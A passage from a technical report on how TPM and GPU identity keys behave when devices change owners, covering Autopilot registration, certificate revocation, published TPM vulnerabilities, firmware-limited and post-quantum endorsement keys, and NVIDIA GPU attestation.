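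His example works because his script creates the AK as an ordinary key. If the AK were a primary key, the new owner could derive it again and the server would accept the device as before.

### Identity keys from the factory and from the owner

Many routers, servers and industrial machines come with an identity key certified by the manufacturer. In the IEEE 802.1AR standard, this identity is an initial device identifier (IDevID). Its certificate usually gives the device's model and serial number. The owner can add a local device identifier (LDevID), with a certificate that names the device using the owner's naming scheme.

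Devices use these keys to log in. When a device opens a TLS connection, the type of encrypted connection websites use, it can send its IDevID certificate and sign a challenge from the server, according to the Trusted Computing Group. A login key has to sign data from outside the TPM, so it is a poor choice for quotes. Manufacturers therefore often pair the IDevID with an initial attestation key (IAK), and owners can pair the LDevID with a local attestation key (LAK).

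| Key | Who certifies it | Main use | When the owner changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDevID | Manufacturer | Logging in | Stays the same |
| IAK | Manufacturer | Signing quotes | Stays the same |
| LDevID | Owner | Logging in | The new owner should create another |
| LAK | Owner | Signing quotes | The new owner should create another |

The Trusted Computing Group expects an IDevID to be stable for the device's lifetime. It treats the LDevID as optional. The LDevID certificate names the device in one owner's scheme, so the next owner has no use for it.

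The names IDevID and LDevID indicate who certified a key, not how the TPM made it. If a company derived its LDevID key from the endorsement seed, that key lasts as long as the factory's IDevID key.

Keylime, an open-source attestation program, depends on two factory keys, the IDevID and IAK, which the TPM can derive again after a clear. According to Keylime's *IDevID and IAK*, the program on the device regenerates both keys from one of five standard templates and compares them with the manufacturer's certificates. Registration fails if they don't match. A server's buyer can therefore clear the TPM, install Keylime and get the same IDevID and IAK that the seller had. Keylime then has the IAK certify a new attestation key (AK), so even a key that the buyer has just created can be traced to the IAK.

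NVIDIA (2025) also documents an IAK that comes from the endorsement hierarchy. The facility that provisions the device certifies this key, under a chain of authorities that ends with NVIDIA's root.

### A TPM that nobody can clear

STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM-IDevID* (2025) describes a TPM that the company sells with an IDevID and an IAK already in place. The chip generates both key pairs itself, on the P-384 elliptic curve. Their certificates stay in its non-volatile memory and do not expire before the end of the year 9999.

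Each certificate contains the chip's serial number and a SHA-256 hash of its RSA endorsement key (EK) certificate. Anyone who receives the IDevID certificate can therefore link it to the IAK and, with a copy of the EK certificate, to the EK.

STMicroelectronics ships the chip with TPM2_Clear disabled and permanently locked. The company acknowledges that this deviates from the TPM library, where the platform firmware can always turn the command back on. It locks the command because an attacker could otherwise delete the certificates and stop the device from identifying itself. Customers who order their own version can choose whether clearing is disabled.

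The disabled command makes the chip's passwords more important, because a new owner can't reset them with a clear. The chip calculates each one from its serial number and a master value:

password = last 16 bytes of SHA-256(serial number ‖ master value)

For the standard version, STMicroelectronics prints the master values for the factory keys, the endorsement hierarchy and lockout in the same document. Anyone who can send commands to the chip can read the serial number from its certificates without a password, and can therefore work out these three passwords unless somebody has changed them.

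The master value for the owner authorization is a random number that STMicroelectronics doesn't share with buyers of the standard version. These buyers apparently can't create primary keys in the storage hierarchy, and strictly speaking, the chip has no TPM owner.

A company selling a device with this chip can't follow the usual steps. Any ordinary keys in the endorsement hierarchy will still load from a saved bundle, so the company has to delete every copy of those bundles and revoke the certificates. If it changed the endorsement or lockout password, it also has to restore the factory value or give the buyer the new one. A customer with its own master values should hand over only the passwords for the device it is selling, because the master values would also unlock its other devices.

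STMicroelectronics also publishes a template for the owner's keys, the LDevID and LAK. The template is for TPM2_CreatePrimary and requires the endorsement password, so both are primary keys in the endorsement hierarchy. Its "unique" field can make one key differ from another, but STMicroelectronics fills it with the fixed text IDEVID or IAK. Two successive owners will therefore get the same keys unless they replace that text with a random value.

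### Certificates that outlive their keys

Clearing a TPM may destroy a private key, but the key's certificate remains formally valid until it expires or the authority revokes it.

If nobody can recreate the key, the leftover certificate is mostly harmless. The former owner should still revoke it, because the clear may have failed or a copy of the key may exist elsewhere. The company's inventory may also count every valid certificate as a machine it still has.

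The danger is greater if the TPM can derive the key again. Suppose the company made its laptop's LDevID from a published template, and the certificate has three years left. The company clears the TPM and sells the laptop, but forgets to revoke the certificate. The buyer could then do this:

1. She finds a copy of the certificate, perhaps in a leftover backup. The company had no particular reason to protect it.
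2. She gives the TPM the published template and gets the company's old private key.
3. She connects to the company's network, presents the certificate and has the TPM sign the server's challenge.
4. The server finds a trusted issuer, a date that hasn't passed and a correct signature, and admits the laptop as a company machine.

If the LAK's certificate has not been revoked, she could also send quotes to the company that appear to come from one of its own machines. If the company releases configuration files or disk keys to any machine whose PCR values look right, she could get them by starting the expected software.

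To revoke a certificate, the authority adds it to a published list or reports it as revoked when a server checks its status. Revocation works only if the company's servers make that check. An authority can also issue certificates that last a few days and renew them automatically. A sold laptop's certificate then expires soon after the company stops renewing it, even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

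The company can't revoke an IDevID certificate, because the manufacturer issued it, and a revocation would harm the buyer. The company instead has to remove the device from its own lists of permitted machines. STMicroelectronics supplies each reel of chips with a file of their IDevID and IAK certificates, so that customers can load the certificates into a cloud service before the chips arrive. A customer could easily load a whole reel and years later sell some of the devices without removing their entries. The buyer of one could then log in to the customer's service with her device's factory key.

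### Windows Autopilot

The company may also have registered its laptop with Windows Autopilot. According to Microsoft's *Deployment process*, registration involves uploading the laptop's hardware hash and linking the laptop to the company's tenant, its account in Microsoft's cloud. A reseller can do this for the company. When someone later sets up Windows on the laptop and connects it to the internet, Microsoft matches it to the registration and sends the company's settings.

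The hardware hash is really a bundle of encoded data about the machine. *Breaking down the Windows Autopilot hardware hash* (2022) explains that it includes the time of capture and the Windows version, so it changes with every capture. Microsoft therefore parses the data and compares only certain critical fields.

The bundle also contains the public endorsement key and the EK certificate, according to Patch My PC's *Autopilot motherboard replacements deregistration procedure* (2025). A clear changes neither of these, and it has no effect on Microsoft's records. If the company never removed the registration, the buyer can clear the TPM, erase the disk and reinstall Windows, and then meet a login page for a company where she has no account. (The Dell machine whose endorsement key changed after a clear might no longer match, though other fields could still identify it.)

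If she works for another company and tries to register the laptop there, she gets error 808, ZtdDeviceAssignedToOtherTenant. She then has to ask the seller to remove the registration or contact Microsoft Support, which must first verify who owns the laptop, so a receipt from the sale is worth keeping. Microsoft's newer version, Autopilot Device Preparation, no longer needs the hash in advance, but Patch My PC warns that a registration with another tenant still interferes.

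Microsoft's *Registration overview* says to remove the Autopilot registration from any device that shouldn't go through Autopilot, which clearly includes one that the company has sold. The seller should also remove any records of the laptop in Intune and in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of accounts. Microsoft's *TPM attestation* describes how its Device Provisioning Service, which sets up connected devices in the Azure cloud, uses endorsement keys too, so a company that sells such a device should check for an enrolment there.

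Removing the registration doesn't delete the seller's copies of the hardware hash. Configuration Manager, Microsoft's tool for administering computers, automatically collects the hashes of existing Windows machines and can export them to a file, according to Microsoft's *Manually register devices with Windows Autopilot*. A seller who uploads an old file by mistake could presumably register the laptop to themselves again. A buyer with her own tenant can guard against this by registering the laptop first, but a private buyer usually has no tenant.

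### When a repair shop replaces the board

Autopilot registrations also cause trouble when a laptop needs a new motherboard. Dell's *Deregister Microsoft Autopilot Before Repairing the Motherboard or Replacing the System* explains that the registration follows the board. If the shop repairs the old board and puts it in someone else's laptop, that person may see the first company's login page. The first company's laptop now has a replacement board that Microsoft doesn't associate with it, or one still registered to a third company's tenant.

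Microsoft's procedure is to deregister a device before replacing its motherboard. Karsten Kleinschmidt quoted it in 2021 in reply to RonaldvdMeer (2019), in *Autopilot and Replaced motherboard*, a forum thread about a laptop that Autopilot no longer recognised after a repair. After the replacement, the company that owns the laptop has to register it again with a new hash. Dell's *Solving the Autopilot Motherboard Repair Challenge* explains that one reason is the replacement board's new Windows licence key, which changes the hash.

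A company may be unable to follow this order if the board fails without warning, but it can still use another computer to remove the registration, because the record is in Microsoft's cloud.

Manufacturers disagree about who else can remove a registration. Getac's *Steps / Guides before repair for device registered with Windows Autopilot* tells customers that manufacturers can't do it. Dell's repair article says that only the person or company that registered the device can deregister it. But Dell's article on solving the repair problem says support staff can help a customer deregister a factory-fitted board after matching the laptop's service tag to the customer and taking the board's serial number. Dell may have gained this ability after it wrote the stricter advice. Sellers may not get the same help from other brands.

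Microsoft began supporting automatic re-enrolment after a board replacement in November 2022, according to Dell's *Replacement Hardware Bound to Windows Autopilot*. It works only if nobody resets Windows during or after the repair, presumably because the existing installation shows that the laptop still belongs to the same company. Patch My PC later reported in *Autopilot hardware hash remediation* that Microsoft seemed to be dropping the feature without an announcement.

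Even when automatic re-enrolment connects the repaired laptop to the right company, the old board may still be registered to that company when it reaches its next user.

### Signing a device over to the buyer

FIDO Device Onboard (FDO), a standard for setting up devices automatically, gives each device an ownership voucher, which is a chain of signatures. The manufacturer signs the first buyer's public key, and each seller then signs the next buyer's public key.

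According to the FIDO Alliance (2023), a device with a TPM that uses the standard first looks up its owner's network address. It then runs a protocol called Transfer Ownership 2, in which the device and the owner authenticate each other, create an encrypted connection and configure the device. The device accepts the new owner only if the voucher leads from the manufacturer's key to the owner's.

Autopilot requires the seller to delete a record, whoever the buyer is, whereas FDO requires the seller's signature authorising one particular buyer. The buyer can't set up an FDO device without that signature, so she notices straight away if the seller forgets it. If the seller forgets to delete the Autopilot record, she may not notice until she reinstalls Windows months later, when the seller may be hard to reach.

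Autopilot and FDO both leave an honest buyer stuck if the seller has gone out of business or won't help. Autopilot at least has a central operator that can examine a receipt and correct the record. FDO also has a privacy drawback, since anyone who receives the voucher can see the chain of earlier owners' keys. An owner can avoid passing on that history by giving the device new credentials and starting a new voucher.

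### Privacy for the buyer and protection from theft

If a used laptop is still registered to the company that sold it, Microsoft can see that the machine is now in use at the buyer's network address each time she sets up Windows. The login page may also show her the company's name, which the company might have preferred to keep private if it sold the laptop through a dealer.

An IDevID is worse for privacy because it identifies the device to every server that receives its certificate. A server that the seller connected to receives the same serial number when the buyer connects. The Trusted Computing Group says that an IDevID doesn't preserve privacy, and that personal computers and phones should usually not disclose a strong identity without their owner's consent, so an IDevID that is on by default may be a bad idea for them. A router or an industrial valve controller doesn't need this privacy,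 and there is good reason for other machines to verify its identity before trusting it.

The same persistence helps a company whose laptop is stolen. A thief may be able to clear the TPM, but he can't remove the Autopilot registration. When he or his customer reinstalls Windows and goes online, the company's login page appears, which makes the laptop harder to sell to anyone who checks.

Autopilot's protection against theft is limited. A thief can install Linux, which doesn't check for Autopilot registration, replace the board at some cost, or sell the screen, memory and battery as parts. An expired or missing registration gives no warning. Autopilot also can't distinguish a stolen laptop from one whose seller forgot to deregister it. That requires evidence from outside the machine, such as a receipt or a police report.

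Before paying, a buyer can check whether the laptop is still registered to another organisation by resetting Windows, connecting to the internet and going through the first setup screens with the seller present. If that organisation's login page appears, the seller can have the registration removed on the spot or explain why he can't.

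## What happens when the permanent key can no longer be trusted?

Clearing a used laptop's TPM leaves the factory endorsement key (EK) in place, even if the seller also removes every registration. The buyer normally wants to keep this key because the manufacturer's certificate covers it. But if a former owner managed to extract the endorsement seed, he can derive the same private EK on his own computer and decrypt any challenge that a certificate authority encrypts to it. He can then get certificates for attestation keys (AKs) kept in ordinary software and use them to sign false reports that seem to come from a genuine TPM.

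Clearing the TPM doesn't stop someone who has copied its private endorsement key (EK), because a clear leaves the endorsement seed unchanged. Replacing the seed with TPM2_ChangeEPS wouldn't stop him either, since he would still have the old private key and its factory certificate would still be valid. The buyer would lose her certified identity while he kept a working copy of it. If an authority notices his false reports and blocks the EK, it shuts out the buyer too.

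### Earlier failures

In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed that an Infineon software library, used in the company's TPMs and smart cards, generated weak RSA keys. The flaw became known as ROCA. To save time, the library built every prime in this form:

p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed product of small primes, so only k and a vary, and each prime has much less randomness than its length suggests. The researchers estimated that factoring a 2048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. The remedy was to update the firmware and then create new keys. A user who cleared the TPM before updating would have got another weak storage root key. An update also couldn't repair an EK that the weak generator had already produced, because a stronger key wouldn't match the factory certificate.

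Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues disclosed *TPM-FAIL* in 2019. The time that Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip took to make an elliptic-curve signature varied slightly with a secret number chosen for each signature. By timing many signatures, the researchers recovered a key from the Intel TPM in 4 to 20 minutes on the machine itself, and a VPN server's key in about five hours over a fast network. Intel issued new firmware, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip. Standard EKs don't sign, so the attack mostly threatened AKs and other signing keys, which their holders could replace.

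*faulTPM* (2023), by Jacob, Werling and colleagues, describes the case closest to the buyer's problem. They disturbed the supply voltage of AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors and extracted the secret that encrypts the firmware TPM's saved data, which includes its seeds. They needed about $200 of equipment and two to three hours with the machine. A strong passphrase can still protect the disk. However, a firmware update can't readily fix how hardware responds to voltage changes, and it can't make a copied seed secret again. Any former owner or repair shop has had the laptop long enough to carry out the attack, and the buyer has no obvious way to find out whether one of them tried.

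### Two flaws disclosed in August 2026

On 11 August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws in its reference code, which many TPM makers build on. Both affect every revision up to and including version 184.

CVE-2026-6726 lets an attacker get a certificate for a key that no TPM protects. The code kept keys and some temporary data in the same area of memory without separating them properly, so a TPM could confirm that it held a key when it didn't. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), an attacker could use such a key to falsify PCR quotes or log in as a device. Part of the problem is that the code left old contents in freed memory slots, even after a clear.

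CVE-2026-6727 is a timing leak in which the time the TPM takes to decrypt something with an RSA key depends slightly on the decrypted data. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026), an attacker who times many decryptions can recover a message encrypted to the key. Such messages include challenges from a certificate authority, private keys being imported into the TPM, and the random values that protect sessions between software and the TPM.

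| | CVE-2026-6726 | CVE-2026-6727 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main danger | Certificates for keys outside any TPM | Disclosure of data encrypted to RSA keys, including the RSA EK |
| Severity out of 10, CVSS 3.1 | 7.9 (high) | 6.0 (medium) |
| Severity out of 10, CVSS 4.0 | 8.5 (high) | 8.3 (high) |
| Found by | Liran Perez and Zecharye Galitzky, Intel | Shai Sarfati and Yanai Moyal, Intel |

Neither flaw reveals the private EK, so corrected firmware can make the key usable again, which it couldn't do if the seed had leaked. But the Trusted Computing Group says its minimal patch significantly reduces the timing leak without eliminating it, and it expects TPM makers to use a well-tested cryptographic library for RSA decryption.

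An attacker needs privileged access to the TPM on the machine itself, but attestation is supposed to work even if the verifier doesn't trust the machine's administrator. The seller of a laptop may have had this access for years. Suppose he used one of the flaws before the sale to get a certificate for an AK that he keeps in software. The buyer can update the firmware and clear the TPM, but neither step affects a key that was never inside the TPM. The authority's records still link his false AK to her laptop's EK. Once a firmware update has fixed the timing leak in a TPM, the Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends revoking all of its attestation keys and issuing new certificates. The same precaution makes sense for CVE-2026-6726.

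It is unclear how many TPMs are vulnerable. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) covers 37 vendors and other organisations. On 12 August it listed AMD and Intel as affected by both flaws, and Absolute Software, Ampere Computing, Meta and libtpms (a software TPM) as not affected. It listed the other 31 as "unknown", which does not mean their products are safe. These include NVIDIA, as well as Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton, which make separate TPM chips.

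The libtpms project had already fixed the memory problem in its own copy of the code, under a CVE number from 2021. The flaw remained in the reference code for about five more years.

AMD had fixes ready before the disclosure. Its *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists firmware for EPYC 4004 server processors that AMD released to computer makers on 31 May 2026. Users then have to wait for the computer maker to issue a BIOS update, which may never happen for an old machine.

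### Checking that a key is in the TPM

A certificate authority can protect itself against CVE-2026-6726 without waiting for every TPM to get new firmware. It needs a signed statement from the TPM containing the AK's name and its qualified name, which also depends on whatever is above the key in its hierarchy. The two values differ for a key inside the TPM, because such a key always has something above it, but they are equal if the TPM has loaded only the public part of an outside key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) therefore tells authorities to reject any statement in which the two are equal.

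The original credential exchange gives the authority no such statement, because the TPM only returns a secret. The replacement comes from guidance that the Trusted Computing Group published in October 2025, ten months before the disclosures, to help verifiers learn a TPM's firmware version. It works like this:

1. The laptop sends the authority its EK certificate.
2. The authority checks the certificate and creates a random HMAC key for this exchange only. It encrypts the key to the EK in a form that the TPM can import.
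3. The laptop imports the HMAC key into the TPM and loads both it and the AK.
4. The TPM uses the HMAC key to authenticate a statement that contains the AK's name, its qualified name and the TPM's current firmware version.
5. The authority recomputes the HMAC, compares the two names, checks that the statement refers to the right AK and decides whether to accept the firmware version. It then issues the certificate.

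The HMAC key is restricted, so the TPM won't use it on a false statement written by outside software. Only the authority and the TPM should have the key. The exchange takes no more network trips than the old one, and every TPM 2.0 supports HMAC keys. In a shorter variant, the TPM uses the HMAC key to certify itself, which lets an IT department check, without creating an AK, that a firmware update took effect.

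The flaw doesn't affect statements about the key's creation, so an authority can also ask for one of those. The laptop then needs the data that the TPM produced when it created the AK, which its software may not have kept. A DAA key can replace the HMAC key only if the authority uses this option, because the qualified name is always empty in the ordinary statements that a DAA key signs.

For authorities that can't easily change their protocol, the Trusted Computing Group added a second label, IDENTITY2, to the old exchange. Corrected TPMs accept both IDENTITY2 and the usual IDENTITY. An uncorrected TPM can't open a challenge with the new label, so a correct reply indicates that the TPM has the fix. The laptop's software doesn't need to change, but an owner who can't get new firmware can't enrol.

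Importing an HMAC key doesn't by itself solve the timing problem. If the EK is an RSA key, an attacker could use CVE-2026-6727 to recover the HMAC key during the import and then forge the statement. An authority that still accepts RSA EKs needs another defence.

### Moving away from RSA, and deadlines

The simplest defence is to use an elliptic-curve EK, because the timing leak affects only RSA. PC TPMs have had to support elliptic curves since 2015, and the Trusted Computing Group says certificates for elliptic-curve EKs have been required since 2020.

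An older TPM may have a factory certificate only for its RSA key. It can still derive an elliptic-curve EK from the same seed, and the authority can use the RSA key once to confirm that the new key is in the same TPM. The authority has to trust that no attacker is exploiting the leak at that moment, since an attacker could substitute their own key. An IT department can reduce this risk by confirming the new key while its staff install the corrected firmware. A buyer who enrols from home can't give the authority that assurance.

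If an authority has to keep using RSA, it can set a deadline for the reply. An attacker needs to observe about one decryption for each bit he recovers. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a TPM that takes 100 milliseconds for each operation with a 2048-bit key:

100 seconds ÷ 0.1 seconds = 1,000 operations

With a deadline of 100 seconds, the attacker can recover fewer than half of the 2,048 bits, while an honest TPM needs to decrypt only once. The authority must base the deadline on the fastest vulnerable TPM it accepts. If one needed only 5 milliseconds per observation, an attacker could make the same 1,000 observations in 5 seconds. The authority can also send several challenges together. Because a TPM normally handles one command at a time, each extra challenge multiplies the attacker's work but requires only one more decryption from an honest TPM.

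A deadline protects only a live exchange. An attacker who has recorded a private key encrypted to the EK for import can keep trying to decrypt it for as long as he has access to the unpatched TPM.

### Revoking an EK certificate

Only the issuer, usually the TPM's maker, can revoke an EK certificate. The Trusted Computing Group allows the certificate to include the address of a revocation list or of a server that reports whether the certificate is still valid, but doesn't require either. It makes the TPM vendor responsible for providing some revocation mechanism but doesn't specify how to recover if an attacker compromises the vendor's certificate authority. If a certificate includes neither address, a verifier may keep accepting it until it expires, which could be in the year 9999 for a server's TPM.

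After an attack like faulTPM, a TPM maker also has to decide which certificates to revoke without knowing which TPMs had their seeds copied. If it revokes the certificates of every vulnerable TPM, it locks out all the honest owners, but if it revokes none, the copied keys keep working. I know of no general rule that resolves this.

Verifiers can instead keep their own lists of TPM models and firmware versions that they don't trust. The EK certificate isn't enough for this because it records the factory firmware version, so a verifier that rejects the old version would also reject a laptop whose owner has installed the fix. The exchange with the imported HMAC key gives the verifier the current version, but the verifier then relies on the firmware to report it correctly. A former owner with a copy of the seed could also decrypt the HMAC key on his own computer and claim any version.

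### Endorsement keys that change with the firmware

Version 1.83 of the TPM library introduced firmware-limited keys, which depend on the exact firmware the TPM is running. The design treats the TPM as a small computer with two layers of code: a bootloader, which runs first, and the main firmware, which carries out TPM commands. The Trusted Computing Group describes one approach, in which the bootloader contains a certificate authority of its own. When the TPM starts, the bootloader does the following:

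1. It computes a hash of the main firmware before that firmware runs.
2. It combines the hash with a secret that only the bootloader knows.
3. It derives an EK from the result.
4. It signs a certificate that contains the public EK and the hash of the firmware.

In outline, the value behind the key is

firmware secret = Derive(bootloader secret, H(firmware))

Installing corrected firmware changes the hash, and the TPM gets a new EK and certificate. The old firmware can't compute the new key. If an attacker used a firmware flaw to steal the old EK, verifiers can refuse that key because its certificate identifies the flawed firmware.

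| | Ordinary EK | Firmware-limited EK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who certifies it | Usually the TPM's maker, at the factory | The bootloader, inside the TPM |
| After a clear | Same key | Same key |
| After a firmware update | Same certified key | New key and new certificate |
| After a return to old firmware | Same key | The old key, with a certificate that names the old firmware |

The buyer of a laptop with such a TPM could get rid of a stolen identity by updating the firmware, but not by clearing the TPM. She wouldn't need the seller's help or a new factory certificate. This works only if verifiers require the firmware-limited EK and reject its old version. If they still accept an ordinary EK from the same TPM, a thief who has copied that key can keep using it.

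The permanent part of the identity is now the bootloader's secret and its signing key. The TPM's maker has to certify that signing key, or nobody has reason to trust the certificates it signs. The bootloader is smaller than the main firmware and does less, so it should have fewer flaws. But a flaw in the bootloader, or a hardware attack that extracts its secrets, brings back the original problem, and updating the main firmware won't fix it.

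The EK changes after every firmware update, even one that only adds a feature. Any AK the software stored beneath the old EK becomes unusable, so the laptop has to enrol again. A company that recognises its machines by a list of EK hashes has to update the list. If the bootloader's signing key is unique to the chip, a verifier could use it to recognise the TPM across updates, which helps the company but also makes the chip traceable from one owner to the next.

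Buyers can't count on a TPM having firmware-limited hierarchies, because they are not mandatory in the December 2025 draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0*, which sets the requirements for TPMs in PCs. A TPM can also have trouble proving that its firmware hasn't been rolled back to an old version, because rollback protection differs between makers. The Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers who aren't sure about this to check each TPM as often as practical.

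### Quantum-resistant endorsement keys

An EK can also become unsafe without any mistake by the TPM's maker. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private half of an RSA or elliptic-curve EK from the public half, which is in the certificate. The attacker would need only a copy of the certificate, which any former owner or certificate authority may have, and not the laptop itself.

Version 185 of the TPM library has two quantum-resistant algorithms. ML-KEM lets a sender agree on a secret with the holder of a private key, so it suits endorsement keys (EKs). ML-DSA makes signatures, so it suits attestation keys (AKs). The Trusted Computing Group points out that an ML-KEM EK also protects data that someone records today, hoping to decrypt it later.

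The Trusted Computing Group calls a TPM "PQC-ready" (ready for post-quantum cryptography) if it meets version 1.07 of the PC profile. The December 2025 draft of that profile requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA at one of the two higher strengths the standards define. The group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026), which correct the published version, confirm that ML-DSA and two new commands for agreeing on a secret, TPM2_Encapsulate and TPM2_Decapsulate, are mandatory. Under the draft, a maker that installs EK certificates at the factory has to include at least one for an ML-KEM key and one for either a 3072-bit RSA key or a key on the P-384 elliptic curve. The maker can also include a certificate for a 2048-bit RSA key, but that certificate no longer meets the requirement.

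The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) calls a TPM "PQC-upgradable" if a firmware update can bring it up to this standard. The update process must also be quantum-safe, since an attacker who could forge the maker's signature could install their own firmware. As of August 2026, the group hadn't yet opened its certification programme to PQC-ready TPMs, so buyers had to rely on the vendor's claims. Having a PQC-ready TPM also doesn't mean that the rest of the laptop is quantum-safe.

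After such an update, an old TPM can derive an ML-KEM endorsement key from the seed it has had since the factory. The strongest version of ML-KEM requires a seed of at least 512 bits, which PC TPMs should already have because they have had to support 256-bit AES since 2017.

The new key doesn't come with a factory certificate, because the seed can't yield the manufacturer's signature. There are a few ways around this:

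- The manufacturer can plan ahead. The draft profile allows it to release ML-KEM certificates through a later firmware update, and the TPM's older EK certificate then states which firmware version is necessary.
- The manufacturer can run a service that certifies new keys after checking the old EK, but nothing obliges it to.
- A company or another certificate authority can use the old EK to vouch for the new one, as in the move from RSA to elliptic curves.

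Both methods that rely on the old EK can be trusted only until attackers can calculate its private half. After that, an attacker could have his own ML-KEM key certified as the laptop's. The owner should therefore arrange the change before then. If she waits too long, or buys the laptop too late, the TPM will have a quantum-resistant key, but she will have no convincing way to prove where it came from.

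Storage is a smaller problem. The draft profile estimates that an ML-KEM certificate with an ML-DSA signature can take up about 8,000 bytes, including 4,627 for the signature. The TPM can rebuild the ML-KEM key from a secret of only 64 bytes. An old TPM may have no room for the certificate, but software can keep it on the disk.

### What the 2026 factoring records mean

Ordinary computers also keep getting better at factoring. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that two long-standing challenge numbers, RSA-260 (862 bits) and RSA-896 (896 bits), had been factored. The previous record, from 2020, was 829 bits.

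A 2048-bit EK is much further away than these numbers suggest. The best published method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve, and the usual estimate of its running time is

work ≈ exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Here N is the number to factor. The exponent is about 57 for an 896-bit number and about 81 for a 2048-bit one, so factoring the larger number takes roughly e^24, or about 30 billion, times as much work. The formula leaves out factors that matter in practice, but no plausible correction would make it feasible to factor a 2048-bit number with the same method.

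The records are therefore no reason to distrust 2048-bit EKs today. A much faster factoring algorithm would be a reason, but the formula can't predict whether someone will find one. For a laptop on sale now with an RSA endorsement key, the timing leak is the more urgent danger because an attacker can exploit it with existing computers.

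## How do accelerators hold an identity today, and do they have an owner to clear?

Suppose the company that sold its laptop also sells a used AI server. If the server has a TPM on its motherboard, the company can clear the TPM in the usual way. But the server's accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, have their own identity keys, which clearing the TPM doesn't affect.

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have a permanent key similar to an endorsement key. Their published descriptions mention no equivalent of a TPM owner, so there is apparently nothing to clear. Two open-source designs, Caliptra (a security block that chip makers build into their processors) and OpenTitan (a security chip), do give each owner its own keys.

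### The key inside an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA GPUs use their identity mainly for confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a machine without exposing their data to its operator. The CPU encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, and since the H100, this protection has extended to the GPU. Before sending any data, the customer needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and running unmodified firmware.

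NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs hold an identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's design from patents, open-source drivers and its own experiments. When NVIDIA makes the chip, it burns a unique device identity key into fuses, tiny switches that can each change only once, so nobody can replace the key later. Apparently only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an NVIDIA white paper, also describes a fused key in both Hopper, the H100's generation, and the newer Blackwell.

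The H100 derives its attestation key (AK) from a fused secret and measurements of certain firmware:

AK = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The GPU then uses its permanent device identity key to sign a certificate for its own attestation key (AK). A TPM usually needs an outside authority and a challenge for this step, because most endorsement keys can't sign.

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
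| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | Root authority | NVIDIA's driver |
| Provisioner | Model authority | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | Provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Attestation | Device identity key | The GPU |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. The verifier, which can be a program inside the customer's virtual machine, then does the following:

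1. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online status service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
2. It requests a report from the GPU and checks the AK's signature on it. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some component, such as firmware or configuration.
3. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report.
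4. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

NVIDIA runs the certificate authority through NVIDIA Device Identity Services. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the status service, which reports in real time whether a device's certificate is still good. NVIDIA can therefore withdraw a GPU's identity, and a buyer couldn't install another because the key is in fuses. A customer can run the verifier locally, but Intel notes that it still relies on NVIDIA for the reference values and the certificate status.

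On a current Blackwell system, the customer's verifier checks a report from the CPU, which covers the virtual machine, and another from the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

The AK is not derived from any owner's secret, so the buyer's H100 should produce the same AK if she runs the same firmware as the company did. A TPM similarly recreates a primary AK from a fixed template. Even if the AK changes, anyone who saw the GPU's device identity certificate before the sale can still use it to recognize the GPU.

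### Resets, modes and repairs

Resetting the GPU destroys its session keys, which encrypt traffic between the GPU and the customer's virtual machine. Gu and colleagues counted 44 such keys on an H100, all derived from one secret that the driver and the GPU agree on at the start of a session. The GPU also wipes its protected memory before the rest of the machine can access it again. These steps keep the next customer from reading the previous customer's data, but they don't change the device identity key.

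The GPU stores its confidential-computing mode in a small memory chip that keeps its contents without power. An administrator can change the mode, but the change takes effect only at the next reset. A buyer therefore inherits the seller's mode and, as far as the published descriptions show, can change it without a secret from the seller. Changing the mode probably doesn't change the AK, since Gu and colleagues mention only firmware measurements as the other input, but NVIDIA hasn't published the full calculation. A firmware update changes the AK if it changes measured code.

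Repairs can make a genuine GPU fail attestation. Technicians can permanently disable a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU by burning fuses. The GPU then works normally, but the repair changes the measurements in its attestation report. According to NVIDIA, drivers older than version r550.127.05 don't account for the change and report a mismatch. A buyer who sees that error should update the driver before accusing the seller of tampering.

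### SPDM and its certificate slots

The driver and the GPU agree on their shared secret through a protocol defined in the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) from DMTF, an industry association. Components from many manufacturers use SPDM to present certificates, report measurements and set up encrypted sessions. The party that asks is called the requester, and the component that answers is the responder.

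A responder keeps its certificate chains in up to eight numbered slots, and the requester picks a slot when it asks for a chain or a signed report. Encryption Consulting, a security company, says that slot 0 must contain a chain for the device's own identity, while slots 1 to 7 can hold certificates for other purposes.

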